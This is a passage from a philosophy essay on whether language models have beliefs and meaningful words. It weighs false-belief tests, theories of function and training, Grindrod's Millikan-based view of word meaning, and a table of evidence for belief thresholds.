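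Davidson required a believer to have the concept of belief. One test for this concept is the false-belief story that psychologists tell children. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) argues that models pass such tests by using a general ability to detect a mismatch between two things. When the researchers added the relevant direction to the model's states, its average probability for the correct answer fell from 0.90 to 0.63 on 225 simple questions about location that didn't involve anyone's beliefs. Davidson's defenders could therefore argue, as they do about infants, that models can detect a mismatch without understanding that someone is wrong. But children may well build their concept of belief from general abilities too.

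### Whether the content belongs to the model or its words

Training adjusts a model's settings to reduce its errors, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is enough like natural selection to give the model's states functions. But the errors are in predicting words, and in 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that a system selected for predicting words has functions concerning only words. He has since modified this view.

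One reply is that a process's purpose doesn't determine its means. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and we track the truth as a by-product. A model might likewise predict text by tracking what the text is about. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts this, because a model could presumably learn to predict an artificial language in which no word referred to anything. That shows that successful prediction doesn't always depend on tracking the world, but leaves open whether it does when the text is about real places and people.

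Another reply, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that later training, such as training on people's ratings of whether a chatbot's answers are true, adds functions that do concern the world. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could determine whether a model has content, when most of its impressive abilities come from predicting text. But on a historical theory of function, a model's functions depend on what its training selected for, not on how impressive the results are.

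A little training can change what a state does. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, using 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The base model's states contained this information, but the model made almost no use of it in its answers. After the training, the model was almost perfect on similar news texts and worse than chance on short chat messages. The training may have produced the function of detecting AI-written *news*, or just of detecting some feature that such news tends to have. This is the old disagreement about whether the frog's signal means food or something small, dark and moving.

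Grindrod proposes that a model's words have content whether or not its internal states do. On Millikan's account of language, people keep using a word in the same way because doing so is useful to both speakers and hearers. A particular use of the word gets its meaning from this history and needs no accompanying thought. A sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand has no such history. A language model, however, reproduces words because of how people have used them, so Grindrod concludes that its words are meaningful.

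If this is right, "Yes, but leave room for it to expand" is about milk when it appears on Ana's screen, even if nothing inside the model is about milk. Grindrod also draws on Evans's distinction between people who add information to the use of a name, because they have met its bearer, and people who only pick up the name from others. Ana adds information to the use of her flatmate's name, but she has only picked up "McKinley" from others, as a text-only model has with every name. Picking up names this way is enough to use them meaningfully, but it doesn't give the model beliefs, because a sentence can be meaningful without expressing a belief of whatever produced it.

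### High thresholds without low ones

Language models do best on several conditions that philosophers proposed in order to exclude animals. They can draw consequences and defend a claim in an argument, which no bee can do. But a bee has colour constancy, and a text-only model has no clear example of any perceptual constancy. On a single scale from thermostats to people, the model would therefore rank above the bee for its reasoning but below it on perceptual constancy.

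| Threshold | Best evidence | What it shows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal belief state that the model uses | Laubrock's copied and steered states | Fine-tuned models use information that some base models ignore | General truth directions may not guide answers |
| Perceptual constancy | A stable map of places in a text-only model | Some information doesn't depend on wording | Reading about a place isn't perceiving it |
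| Tracking a situation | Edited board states in Othello; Okcu and colleagues' grid | Models can encode a situation, and the Othello model used what it encoded | Steering failed to control moves in the grid |
| Detachment | Implanted facts in Slocum and colleagues | One fact can guide several tasks without a reminder | The model may have learned some of the answers in training |
| Recombination and inference | Negated statements; estimates based on implanted facts | Models can combine facts and apply them to new questions | Models may learn consequences without inferring them |
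| Giving reasons | Implanted facts that survive a debate | Models can defend a claim over several turns | One model used a law and also called it false |
| Concept of belief | False-belief stories | Models can predict what a mistaken person will do | They may only detect a mismatch |
| Function | 2,000 labelled texts changed OLMo 2's judgements | A little training can give stored information a new use | The function may concern text, not the world |
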